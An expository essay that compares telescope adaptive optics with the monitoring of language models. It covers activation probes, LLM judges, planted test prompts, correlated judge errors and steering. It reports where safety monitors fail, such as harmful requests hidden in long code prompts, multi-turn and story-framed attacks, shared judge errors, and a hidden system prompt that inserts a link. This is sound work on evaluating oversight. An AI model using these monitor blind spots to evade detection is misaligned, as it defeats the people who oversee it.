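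A laser star is also too close. Its light spreads from a point 90 kilometres up and fills a cone down to the mirror, while light from the target fills a cylinder. At a height of 10 kilometres, the cone for an 8-metre telescope is only 7.1 metres wide, so the sensor misses the outer 0.4 metres of the air that the target's light crosses. It also measures the pattern in the rest at the wrong scale. Astronomers call this error the cone effect. In a simulation in *TIPTOP* (2023), it lowered the Strehl ratio at 2,200 nanometres from 0.92 to 0.76. The effect gets worse as telescopes get larger, and on a 39-metre telescope the unsampled ring at 10 kilometres would be more than 2 metres wide.

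The remedy is to use several laser stars and combine their measurements into a three-dimensional map of the turbulence. *Laser Tomography Adaptive Optics (LTAO)* (2013) calculates that four sodium stars are enough to cancel the cone effect completely. To enclose all the air above the mirror, each star's angle from the target must be at least the telescope's radius divided by the star's height, or about 9 arcseconds for an 8-metre telescope. Adding deformable mirrors also widens the corrected field. *New challenges for Adaptive Optics* estimates that three mirrors, each matched to a different height, would widen the isoplanatic angle in visible light from 2.2 to 17 arcseconds.

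### Four possible references for a language model

A language model's output has no equivalent of a flat wavefront, because what a good answer looks like depends on the question. Engineers therefore need another source for the reference, and they have four main options.

The first is to use tasks with a checkable answer. A programmer who wants a function that sorts lists can write a unit test, a small program that runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Given 3, 1, 2, the function should return 1, 2, 3. Mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formally written proof. An output counts as correct if it passes the tests or the checker, and the user supplies the tests or the statement of the theorem. The check doesn't require knowing how the model found its answer, and it applies to the output itself, much as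 a planet hunter's guide star appears very close to the planet in the sky.

Checks like these have gaps, though. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes the test above. A proof covers every case of the theorem as written, but that theorem may not be what the user meant. The bigger limitation is that advice, summaries, essays and most conversation have no such check. Neither do many factual questions, since people usually ask them because they don't know the answer.

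Engineers fit probes to labelled examples, which can cover any subject. The correct output is whatever the labellers decided it was. The labellers may be specialists, as in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts. More often they are other language models. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) accepted labels for harmful replies only when two language models agreed with the label the example was built to have, then checked 30–40% of them by hand. Engineers can create synthetic examples where real ones are scarce, just as astronomers create laser guide stars, and both may sample the wrong region.

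What the label describes also matters. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange in which a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests scored the exchange 0.998, while one trained to predict harmful replies scored it 0.069. Both scores were right, but only the second concerns the output.

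A company can write a policy and have a second language model judge each exchange against it, counting an output as correct if the judge finds it compliant. This method covers almost any request, but the judge has to interpret the policy, and different models can interpret it differently. Google DeepMind gave two of its own models the same instructions for spotting cyberattack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% and flagged 6.7%.

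Li and colleagues measured agreement among three AI judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.83 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.44 on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Most of the disagreement on sycophancy came from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Its kappa with the two general-purpose models was 0.24 and 0.28, while their kappa with each other was 0.80. Even perfect agreement would not prove the judges right, since they may share a fault with one another or with the model they judge.

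The last option is for the operator to mix test questions into live traffic, knowing what the model or monitor should do with each. This is the closest in design to a guide star, because a known signal passes through the same system as the unknown one. Suppose an operator plants 1,000 harmful requests and the monitor misses 30. The miss rate for requests of that kind is then about 3%, give or take one percentage point. Such results apply to real use only as far as users' requests resemble the planted ones, and they don't show which real requests the monitor missed. A guide star's light and a galaxy's light cross the same air at the same moment and pick up nearly the same error. Two prompts go through the same weights, but a mistake on one does not carry over to the other, so planted questions can show that a monitor needs repair but cannot correct any particular reply.

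### The Gemini probe study

Google DeepMind's study is the most detailed public test of how a monitor meant for deployment performs on inputs unlike its training data. The team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The 3,175 training prompts consisted of 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 multi-turn attacks. The team left out very long prompts because training on them takes a lot of compute.

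For the long-context test, the team hid harmful requests in prompts full of computer code, up to about a million tokens long. Some requests came before the code, some after it, and some just ahead of the last block. The team had planted the requests, so it knew the right answer for each prompt. Other test sets used conversations that turned malicious over several turns, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. The team set each probe's alarm threshold on separate data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

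| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
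| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts mostly because the irrelevant tokens far outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and the surrounding code has a million tokens that each score −1. The average is about −0.9995, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights must add up to one, so a million irrelevant tokens can still outweigh the few that matter. The rolling-window probe takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest, which in this example is still 10.

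That design needed no long training prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better on long-context attacks but was 22 times as expensive. Taking the highest score risks false alarms, because a prompt with a million tokens has many chances to trigger one. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens missed 0.4% of the long-context attacks but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts.

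On the other shifts, the new design still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than two-fifths of the story attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the text, did better on both, perhaps because it has broader information about what harm looks like. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious input had learned superficial patterns, although the models being probed classified such inputs very accurately when prompted directly. Google has put probes based on the study of the new design into its public Gemini service. But many of that study's results have large error bars, and it covers only users' inputs in one field of misuse.

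### Later tests on other models

Outsiders cannot repeat the Gemini experiment exactly because it depends on Google's own model and traffic. Studies of open models have found similar losses under other shifts, with some exceptions.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They tested the probes in five settings, starting with data like the training set and ending with a single dataset from a different task. A probe scores 1 if it picks out wrong answers as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest probes scored 0.63, 0.46, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.32 in the five settings. On long answers, its score fell from 0.32 to 0.03 at the first change of data. A much simpler method, which uses the probability the model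 assigned to its own answer and needs no training, scored 0.57 on short answers in all five settings.

Probes trained separately on each dataset still worked well, so these failures don't mean the information has disappeared from the activations. Stacey and colleagues conclude instead that the relationship between activations and correctness changes with the kind of data.

Similarly, the AUROC of every probe for high-stakes conversations in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on an outside dataset. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. In an earlier study, the same kind of probe on a much larger model reached about 0.96 on that dataset, compared with 0.755 here, so model size may help. Li and colleagues found that requests mixing several languages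 reduced their probes' performance almost to chance, and that training on ten languages did not help.

Other probes held up better. Ravulapalli and colleagues froze their probe for errors in matching names to words, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. The probe still beat the model's own confidence by an average of 0.10. Li and colleagues' probes for harmful requests scored 0.87 to 0.89 on labels from an outside source, compared with 0.61 for a method based on word frequencies. Both groups' probes faced narrower changes than a public chatbot's monitor does, because Ravulapalli's had a short list of possible answers and Li's only had to recognise harmful requests.

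A monitor can also lose accuracy because the model changes while the inputs stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze linear probes on two open models and then updated the models. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1–3% of cases, but fine-tuning, which is additional training on new examples, did so in 43–54%. Realigning the activations restored all 111 probes that needed repair in the repair test, without any new labels. Astronomers do something similar when a telescope's optics have shifted and they measure the interaction matrix again.

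### The comparison with the isoplanatic angle

Training examples, like a guide star, are a reliable reference only for what is close to them. But an astronomer who knows θ₀ and the target's angular distance from the guide star can calculate before observing how much correction will be lost, and engineers can't make the same calculation for a prompt.

There is no agreed measure of distance between prompts, which can differ in length, language, topic and number of turns. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work on probes for correctness and found no two studies that used the same combination of shifted datasets.

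The size of the loss also depends on the probe. In Google's tests, switching from short to long prompts raised the attention probe's miss rate from 10% to 88% but lowered the rolling-window probe's from 9% to 3%. In adaptive optics, θ₀ at a given wavelength is a property of the air, so replacing the wavefront sensor doesn't change it.

There is also no known law for how a probe's score falls as its training data becomes less like the test data. In astronomy, the expected error grows with the separation between the guide star and the target. In the tests by Stacey and colleagues, the score fell to 0.26 for a probe trained on a single dataset from the same task, but was 0.35 for one trained on several datasets from a different task, which was supposed to be the larger shift. The result also depended on the grader. In the different-task setting, the same probe kept 66% of its original score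 when a language model judged which answers were correct, compared with 51% under the standard grader.

Checkervarty comes closest to measuring a distance. The method is to list the kinds of conversation that a concept covers, collect examples of each, train a probe on one kind and test it on the others. On real examples, the AUROC for the other kinds was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for failures to follow instructions. A probe for high-stakes situations therefore works well on kinds of conversation it wasn't trained on, while a probe for failures to follow instructions does only slightly better than chance.

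The transfer scores are useful for planning training data. For high-stakes situations, examples of one kind nearly cover the rest, but for instructions engineers need examples of every kind, much as a large telescope needs several laser stars. The scores also predicted how many examples a probe would need, to within a factor of two in most cases. But somebody has to list the kinds first, and a kind of request that nobody thought of has no score. Astronomers can use geometry to decide where to point their lasers, but engineers have no equivalent rule for deciding which kinds of request to include.

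Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide the differences between old and new data into an observable part and an unobservable part, and argue that established methods deal only with the observable part. Any distance calculated from the visible features of prompts would have the same limitation. They instead calculate how bad performance could get for a given strength of the unobservable differences. Estimating that strength requires labels from the new data, so an operator would have to collect and label some of its real traffic.

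## Errors that the sensor cannot see

Even with a perfect reference, a wavefront sensor misses part of the error. Some wavefront shapes leave all its readings unchanged, and some distortions arise outside the path of the light it measures. Astronomers can work around most of these blind spots, usually by using information from another source.

### Piston and waffle

The slopes in the four-point example did not reveal the wavefront's average height, which astronomers call piston and can safely ignore. A square grid of lenses also misses waffle, a chessboard pattern of alternating high and low squares that, unlike piston, spoils the image.

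Makidon, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Fundamental Waffle Mode in Early AEOS Adaptive Optics Images*, explain waffle using a single square lens with an actuator at each corner. The sensor measures two slopes:

sₓ = [(h_NE + h_SE) − (h_NW + h_SW)] / 2d

s_y = [(h_NE + h_NW) − (h_SE + h_SW)] / 2d

Here d is the width of the lens, and the h's are the wavefront's heights at the corners, labelled by compass direction. If the north-east and south-west corners rise by 50 nanometres and the other two fall by 50, each side of the square still has an average height of zero. Both slopes are therefore zero, although neighbouring corners differ by 100 nanometres.

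Adding lenses doesn't help, even when there are more slopes than unknown heights. A grid of three by three lenses with four by four actuators yields 18 slopes for 16 heights. Adding or subtracting a lens's two slopes gives the height difference between diagonally opposite corners. If the actuators are coloured like a chessboard, diagonal neighbours have the same colour, so the 18 equations split into nine for the eight black heights and nine for the eight white heights. No measurement links the two sets, so the black actuators could be any distance above the white ones.

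The remedy is to add an equation, containing no data, that sets the average black height equal to the average white height. The mirror then adds no waffle, but it also doesn't correct any waffle in the air. Makidon and colleagues note that this uncorrected waffle is small when each lens covers much less than one Fried parameter.

Without such a rule, a closed loop cannot remove waffle once it is on the mirror. Waffle produces a square grid of ghost images around the star, the nearest at an angle of √2 λ/2d. On AEOS, a 3.6-metre US Air Force telescope in Hawaii with actuators about 11 cm apart, this angle is about 1.1 arcseconds at 800 nanometres. Early images from AEOS, Palomar and Keck all contained significant waffle, which better reconstructors later reduced. The curvature sensor, another design, does not have this problem but misses other errors.

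### The tilt that a laser star hides

A laser guide star cannot reveal the overall tilt of the wavefront because its light crosses the air twice. Turbulence deflects the beam on the way up, so the glowing spot wanders across the sky. The same turbulence deflects the returning light. In the notation of Jouve, Fusco and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the laser guide star uplink tip-tilt using aperture size diversity*, the receiver measures

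R = s_down − s_up

A reading of 0.1 arcseconds could come from a downward tilt of 0.3 and an upward tilt of 0.2, or from a downward tilt of 0.5 and an upward tilt of 0.4. François Rigaut and Eric Gendron described this ambiguity in 1992.

If the same aperture sends the laser beam and receives the returning light, the tilts added on the way up and on the way down cancel, and the reading is always zero. This happens because the round trip to the sodium layer takes about 0.6 milliseconds, too short for the air to change much. Most observatories launch the laser from a separate telescope, as *Event-based Detectors for Laser Guide Star Tip-Tilt Sensing* (2024) describes. The reading is then no longer zero, but it still mixes the two tilts.

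Astronomers use a natural star to measure tilt because its light crosses the air only once. Jouve and colleagues propose a partial alternative. A wide aperture averages over more air than a narrow one, so the tilts measured through the two differ slightly. The team simulated a laser launched through a 0.3-metre aperture, with its light collected over 12 diameters up to about a metre. They fitted a linear formula that estimates the upward tilt from the tilts measured at those 12 diameters over the previous 60 milliseconds.

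In the simplest simulation, the formula reduced the uncertainty in the upward tilt from 232 to 24 milliarcseconds (thousandths of an arcsecond). Adding a second layer of turbulence raised the error to 34. A small mirror in the laser's path could hold the spot steady, and averaging four lasers would leave an error of about 17. On an 8-metre telescope, that error would widen the core of an infrared image from 52 to 70 milliarcseconds. On a 40-metre telescope, it would widen the core from 10 to 48, so a natural star would still be much better. The simulations also left out measurement noise.

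### Errors after the beam splitter

After the beam splitter, the sensor's light and the camera's light pass through separate lenses and mirrors. Astronomers call the distortions that arise there non-common-path errors. Sengupta, Poyneer and colleagues (2026), in *Control algorithms for dual-wavefront sensor single-conjugate adaptive optics*, describe the two signals with a pair of equations. In slightly simpler notation,

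Y = ε + L_sensor and X = ε + L_camera

where ε is the error the mirror leaves in the shared beam, Y is the error at the sensor, X is the error at the camera, and the two L's are the errors added on the separate paths. The loop drives Y to zero, so ε becomes −L_sensor and the camera receives L_camera − L_sensor. With 30 nanometres of error on the sensor's path and −15 on the camera's, the sensor reads zero while the image has an error of −45. The mirror has made the image worse by correcting an error that was never in the camera's light.

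These errors matter most to planet hunters. SAXO+, a planned upgrade to a planet-imaging instrument on the Very Large Telescope, should have about 45 nanometres of them, according to *Non-common path aberration compensation and a dark hole loop* (Goulas, Galicher and colleagues, 2026). At the camera's wavelength of 1,650 nanometres, this lowers the Strehl ratio by only 3%. But the lost light forms speckles, and the existing instrument looks for planets 100,000 times fainter than their stars. These speckles change slowly, as the instrument warms or bends, so they don't average out over a long exposure as atmospheric speckles do, and they can look like planets.

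If engineers know the error that the sensor cannot see, they can add an offset to the sensor's reference so that the loop settles on a wavefront that is flat at the camera. This is harder with a pyramid sensor because its response varies with atmospheric turbulence. When the response falls to half its calibrated value, an optical gain of 0.5, the mirror applies twice the intended offset. In simulations of a bright star, Goulas and colleagues reduced the leftover starlight this way by a factor of up to 20, assuming they knew the error exactly.

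The alternative is to measure the errors at the camera. An ordinary image records the brightness of a speckle but not the phase of its light, which the computer needs to cancel the speckle. The computer therefore pushes two actuators by known amounts, takes four images and works out the phase from the changes. It then finds a mirror shape that darkens a chosen region of the image. In simulations, this reduced the starlight by a factor of up to 200.

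Measurements at the camera have limits too. With a symmetrical aperture, a star slightly out of focus looks the same whether the focus is too near or too far. *Slow focus sensor for the Keck I laser guide star adaptive optics* (2026) describes how a known distortion, astigmatism, removes the ambiguity by stretching the image in one direction if the focus is too near and in the perpendicular direction if it is too far. Camera-based sensors also usually need longer exposures, and many measure only small or broad distortions. Sengupta and colleagues therefore run one alongside a conventional sensor. They filter the conventional sensor's signal so that it controls only rapid changes, which stops the mirror from correcting errors in one sensor's light path at the expense of the other's.

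### A formal definition of observability

Control engineers call a system observable if different starting states always produce different sequences of outputs. Whoever has the outputs can then, in principle, work out the state. For a linear system,

x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t)

x is a list of n numbers describing the state, A determines how the state changes from one step to the next, and C determines what the sensor measures. The readings over n steps are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on, so engineers stack the matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ into one tall matrix. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) gives the test, which goes back to Rudolf Kalman. The system is observable exactly when the stacked matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent.

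A tilt that grows by a constant amount per frame has a state of two numbers, the current tilt and its growth per frame. If the sensor measures the tilt, the stacked rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent, so two successive measurements determine both numbers. If the sensor measures only the growth, both rows are (0, 1), the rank is 1, and no number of frames will determine the starting tilt.

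When the wavefront stays still, A leaves it unchanged, so each new frame repeats the same rows. The four-by-four grid has 16 unknown heights, but the rows have rank 14 because the sensor cannot detect piston or waffle. Averaging more frames reduces the noise but never reveals either pattern.

The rank test is only pass or fail, and a state can pass it while barely affecting the readings. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses a finer measure, the observability Gramian, whose small eigenvalues mark the parts of the state that are hard to observe. For the two nearly identical actuators in the calibration example, the eigenvalues from one frame would be 3.61 for the actuators moving together and 0.01 for them moving in opposite directions.

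### Hidden prompts and visible text

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies the definition of observability to language models, treating the sequence of tokens as the state. A user who can read the whole sequence already has the state, so it is observable. But companies often put a hidden system prompt in front of the user's text. Observability then depends on whether different hidden prompts always lead to different replies.

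The team tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 100 hidden prompts of one token each. The program always chose the most probable next token, and the team compared outputs of up to 100 tokens. The largest group of hidden prompts with identical output contained more than 30% of them (35% according to the graph's caption), although each prompt in the group had produced a different sequence of activations. For LLaMA-2-7B, a larger model, the largest group contained 20%.

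Choosing the most probable token discards much information, so two hidden prompts that give a word probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 may produce the same visible text. The right input can reveal such differences, much as known pushes on the mirror reveal the phase of a speckle. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 with 1,000 hidden prompts, and when they optimised the visible prompt to expose these differences, the largest group of hidden prompts with the same output fell to about 1% of the total. They also constructed a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B begin a reply exactly as it did with a harmless prompt and then insert a link to an outside website. Past output alone therefore cannot rule out a hidden instruction.

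The models were small and the hidden prompts very short, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The operator of a chatbot also knows the system prompt and can record the activations. Later work suggests the activations contain all the information in the input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two input texts produce the same last-layer activations.

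But even complete knowledge of the model's state isn't enough to tell whether its answer is right. If a chatbot says a shop closes at six, its activations are the same whether or not the shop changed its hours last week, so no probe can detect the mistake if the change happened. Other errors leave a trace, like the mismatched names and words that Ravulapalli and colleagues detected. How many errors fall into each group has to be measured. After the activations, the next best source of information is usually a second answer, from the same model or another.

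### Errors that a model repeats

A common check is to ask a model the same question several times and distrust answers that vary. This catches errors that come from unlucky sampling but misses wrong answers that the model repeats, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's most probable answer to a question, sampled 15 more, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning.

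They measured how often this happened in nine models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So as models improve, repeated sampling misses a growing share of the remaining errors.

The team tested one such check, semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of the sampled answers vary. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The score can fall below 0.5 because the wrong answers in this test never varied, while some of the right ones did. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did better, but their AUROC also dropped, from 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors to between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

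Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer, trained a probe on its activations and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the range on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. The method works partly because models often differ in which errors they repeat. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one.

### Errors that models share

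Other measurements show much more overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages are not comparable with the 9.6%, because the study counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only a few wrong options.

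Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors distort evaluations that use one model's answers to grade another's, because the grader marks a wrong answer correct if it chose the same one. The graders in the study consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves.

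Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If k judges make errors of equal size and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging the judges reduces error only as much as

k_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine models was 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out a further danger, that averaging removes random noise much faster than shared bias. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 correct bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, but their random noise falls to 29% of a single judge's. The panel's verdict becomes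 steadier without becoming much more accurate.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges give a reply 7, 8 and 9. The reply might deserve an 8, with the judges' errors averaging zero, or it might deserve a 5, with all three judges overrating it by 3 on top of their individual errors. The scores, and therefore the disagreements between the judges, are the same in both cases.

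This is mathematically very close to piston, in which adding the same amount to every height leaves the slopes unchanged. Losing piston doesn't affect a telescope's image, but here the lost quantity is the error the judges were supposed to find. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the judges need an external anchor, such as an exact checker, or further assumptions about how their errors arise. A single noisy anchor isn't enough to measure the shared error, because the anchor's noise looks like an error common to all the judges. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two anchors that work in different ways.

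### What can be detected without labels

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two models judge the same list of claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If each has an error rate of 20% and the errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong at once in 4% + 4.8% = 8.8% of cases, more than twice the 4% rate for independent errors.

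Some of this false agreement can be detected without knowing which claims are true. The team paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both must share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, each model's answers are consistent and look like a correct judgment. In the paper's example, two models share errors on 10 of 100 pairs but contradict themselves on only 6, so the check misses the other 4.

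A telescope's reconstructor similarly checks that the four height differences around a square add up to zero. Noise usually fails this check, but waffle passes it.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that using probes to read the models' activations, instead of relying on their text answers, reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

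The results of Tan and colleagues support the same conclusion. On the errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated on science questions, its own probe scored 0.825. Adding a much larger model from the same family raised the score to 0.869, and adding one from a different family instead raised it to 0.879. Most of the gain therefore came from using a stronger model rather than an unrelated one.

### Sharing a path and sharing faults

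A telescope's wavefront sensor should share as much of the camera's light path as possible, because it misses errors that arise on the part they don't share. These findings imply the opposite for a judge model, which should differ from the model it judges. It misses the faults they have in common and has a better chance of catching the others.

Astronomers compare starlight with the flat wavefront it has above the atmosphere, so a distortion on the shared path alters the light but not the standard. A judge model's standard, however, comes largely from its own training. If the judge and the model it checks learned the same misconception, the answer and the standard are wrong in the same way, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

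The closest optical equivalent is a laser sent and received through the same aperture, where the tilts on the way up and down cancel. The proposal by Jouve and colleagues works because using different apertures makes the tilts less correlated, just as a second model helps when its errors differ from the first's. A natural star is more like Afrin and Shihab's external anchor, because its light doesn't make the upward trip that causes the ambiguity.

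However, a judge needs the same information as the model. Anthropic's reply-only classifier had trouble with code words that users had defined in the prompt, which is a rough counterpart of a non-common-path error. The ideal judge would have all the model's information without its faults, but more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, which suggests that such a judge will be hard to find.

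### Why engineers cannot list a monitor's blind spots

Before building the telescope, an astronomer can list the shapes that a slope sensor will miss. They are the solutions of Gφ = 0, where G is the matrix that turns heights φ into slopes, and a computer can find all of them from the arrangement of the lenses. Non-common-path errors don't appear in G, but the optical layout shows that they can arise on any surface after the beam splitter. Astronomers still have to measure the size of these errors, and measure it again as the instrument changes.

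For a linear probe on 4,096 activations, engineers can calculate the 4,095 independent directions that the probe misses, but they don't know which faults lie in those directions. The errors in a telescope are heights on a surface, so the list of possible errors is complete from the start. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so planted test questions cover only the faults that somebody has thought of.

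Astronomers can also check the final image, because they know what a single star should look like. Waffle left the measured slopes unchanged, but it put visible ghost images around the star. By contrast, a false AI answer that gets past every monitor may look exactly like a true one until somebody acts on it.

Without labels, even the total number of shared errors is very uncertain. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, for their pairs of opposite claims, the rate of shared contradictions is the best possible lower limit on false agreement. The best upper limit is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. If the two models in their example accepted the same claim in 90 of the 100 pairs, the rate of false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

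## The actuator: what can be undone, and at what cost

A deformable mirror can remove a distortion almost completely because the air damages starlight in a simple way. It delays parts of the wave but leaves the light itself intact. At each point of the aperture the wave has a strength A and a phase, and the air adds an error φ to that phase. Physicists write the result as A e^(iφ). A mirror with the opposite shape subtracts a phase m, which leaves

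A e^(i(φ − m))

When m equals φ, only A remains, and the wave is flat again. If part of a wavefront lags by 100 nanometres, the mirror's surface there has to rise by only 50 nanometres, because raising it shortens the light's path both on the way in and on the way out.

Suppose the two halves of a telescope's aperture each send a light wave of amplitude 1 to the centre of the image. If the waves are in step, their amplitudes add up to 2, and the brightness, which is the square of the total amplitude, is 4. If one half lags by half a wavelength, the waves cancel at the centre and the light lands on either side of it instead. Raising the mirror by a quarter of a wavelength under the lagging half puts the waves back in step and restores the brightness to 4.

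A mirror changes only phase, so it cannot restore light that dust or cloud has absorbed. It also cannot correct the differences in brightness that turbulence creates across the aperture, although these usually matter much less than phase errors.

### The fitting error

A mirror with a limited number of actuators cannot copy the finest ripples in a wavefront. Astronomers call what remains the fitting error. For a mirror with a continuous surface it is

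σ² = 0.28 (d/r₀)^(5/3)

where d is the distance between actuators, scaled up to the size of the main mirror, and r₀ is the Fried parameter. If d equals r₀, the error is 0.28 radians squared and the Strehl ratio can be no better than about 0.76. Halving the spacing cuts the error to 0.088 and raises the limit to 0.92, but it takes four times as many actuators. Halving it again takes sixteen times as many as at the start and raises the limit only to 0.97. For an 8-metre telescope in visible light, with an r₀ of 10 cm, these steps correspond to roughly 6,400, 25,600 and 102,400 actuators.

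The 1,432 actuators of the GRAVITY+ system are about 19 cm apart on this scale. In the same air, fitting error alone would limit the Strehl ratio to 0.96 at 2,200 nanometres but to 0.45 in green light. The system's measured ratio in the infrared is 0.77, so most of the loss has other causes, and more closely spaced actuators would hardly have improved it.

The coefficient depends on how the mirror changes shape. For a mirror made of flat segments that only move in and out, it is about 1.26, so matching a continuous mirror takes about six times as many segments as the continuous mirror has actuators. In a continuous mirror, each actuator also lifts the surface around its neighbours. This is easy to handle because the bumps add together. The interaction matrix records each bump, and the reconstructor computes commands that allow for the overlap.

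### The smallest change that satisfies a probe

Of the methods for correcting a language model, steering is the most like moving a mirror, because it adds something to a signal that is still on its way through the system. The steering rule described earlier comes from Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, a paper first titled *Linearly Controlled Language Generation*. It solves a small optimisation problem at each layer:

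minimise ‖u‖² subject to ζ_min ≤ W·(h + u) + b ≤ ζ_max

Here u is the change to the activations h. In the earlier toy case, W was (3, 4), the upper limit was 5, and the rule added u = (−0.6, −0.8). If h is (2, 1) and b is 0, the reading is 10, and adding u moves the activations to (1.4, 0.2), a change of length 1. To reach the limit by lowering only the first activation would take a change of 1.67, or 1.25 by lowering only the second. The shortest change is parallel to W, because movement at right angles to W, such as (4, −3), doesn't change the reading.

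Amo Alonso and Pavone use the term "dead zone" for the permitted band, where the rule does nothing. Older methods add the same vector to every token, even when no correction is needed. Operators can also state the limit as a probability. If the probe's probability of toxicity must stay at or below 20%, the limit on the reading is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39.

Cheng and Amo Alonso solve each layer separately because minimising the total change over all layers would mean working backwards from the last layer for every token. That is slow, and the layers are too irregular to guarantee the best answer. Their rule responds only to the current reading, whereas PID Steering borrows integral action from control engineering to respond to accumulated past errors as well. Cheng and Amo Alonso's rule also relies on later layers to preserve the change, but some models counteract steering.

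Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering, which pushes activations in a promising direction, from control, which guarantees where they end up. By these definitions, their rule controls the activations but only steers the text. On three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, it reduced toxicity and negativity about as well as competing methods and kept the text the most natural. For both properties, however, the outside classifier whose scores were used to train the probes also graded the steered text. If that classifier mistook sarcasm for praise, the probes would learn the mistake and the grades would not reveal it.

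### Why the shortest change can do more damage

Measuring a change by its length treats every direction in activation space as equally important. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that this is wrong, because some directions carry many more of a model's other features than others do. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along those other features, which works out to

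J = uᵀ Σ u

where the matrix Σ contains the cost of moving in each direction. If Σ charges every direction equally, the shortest change is also the least damaging.

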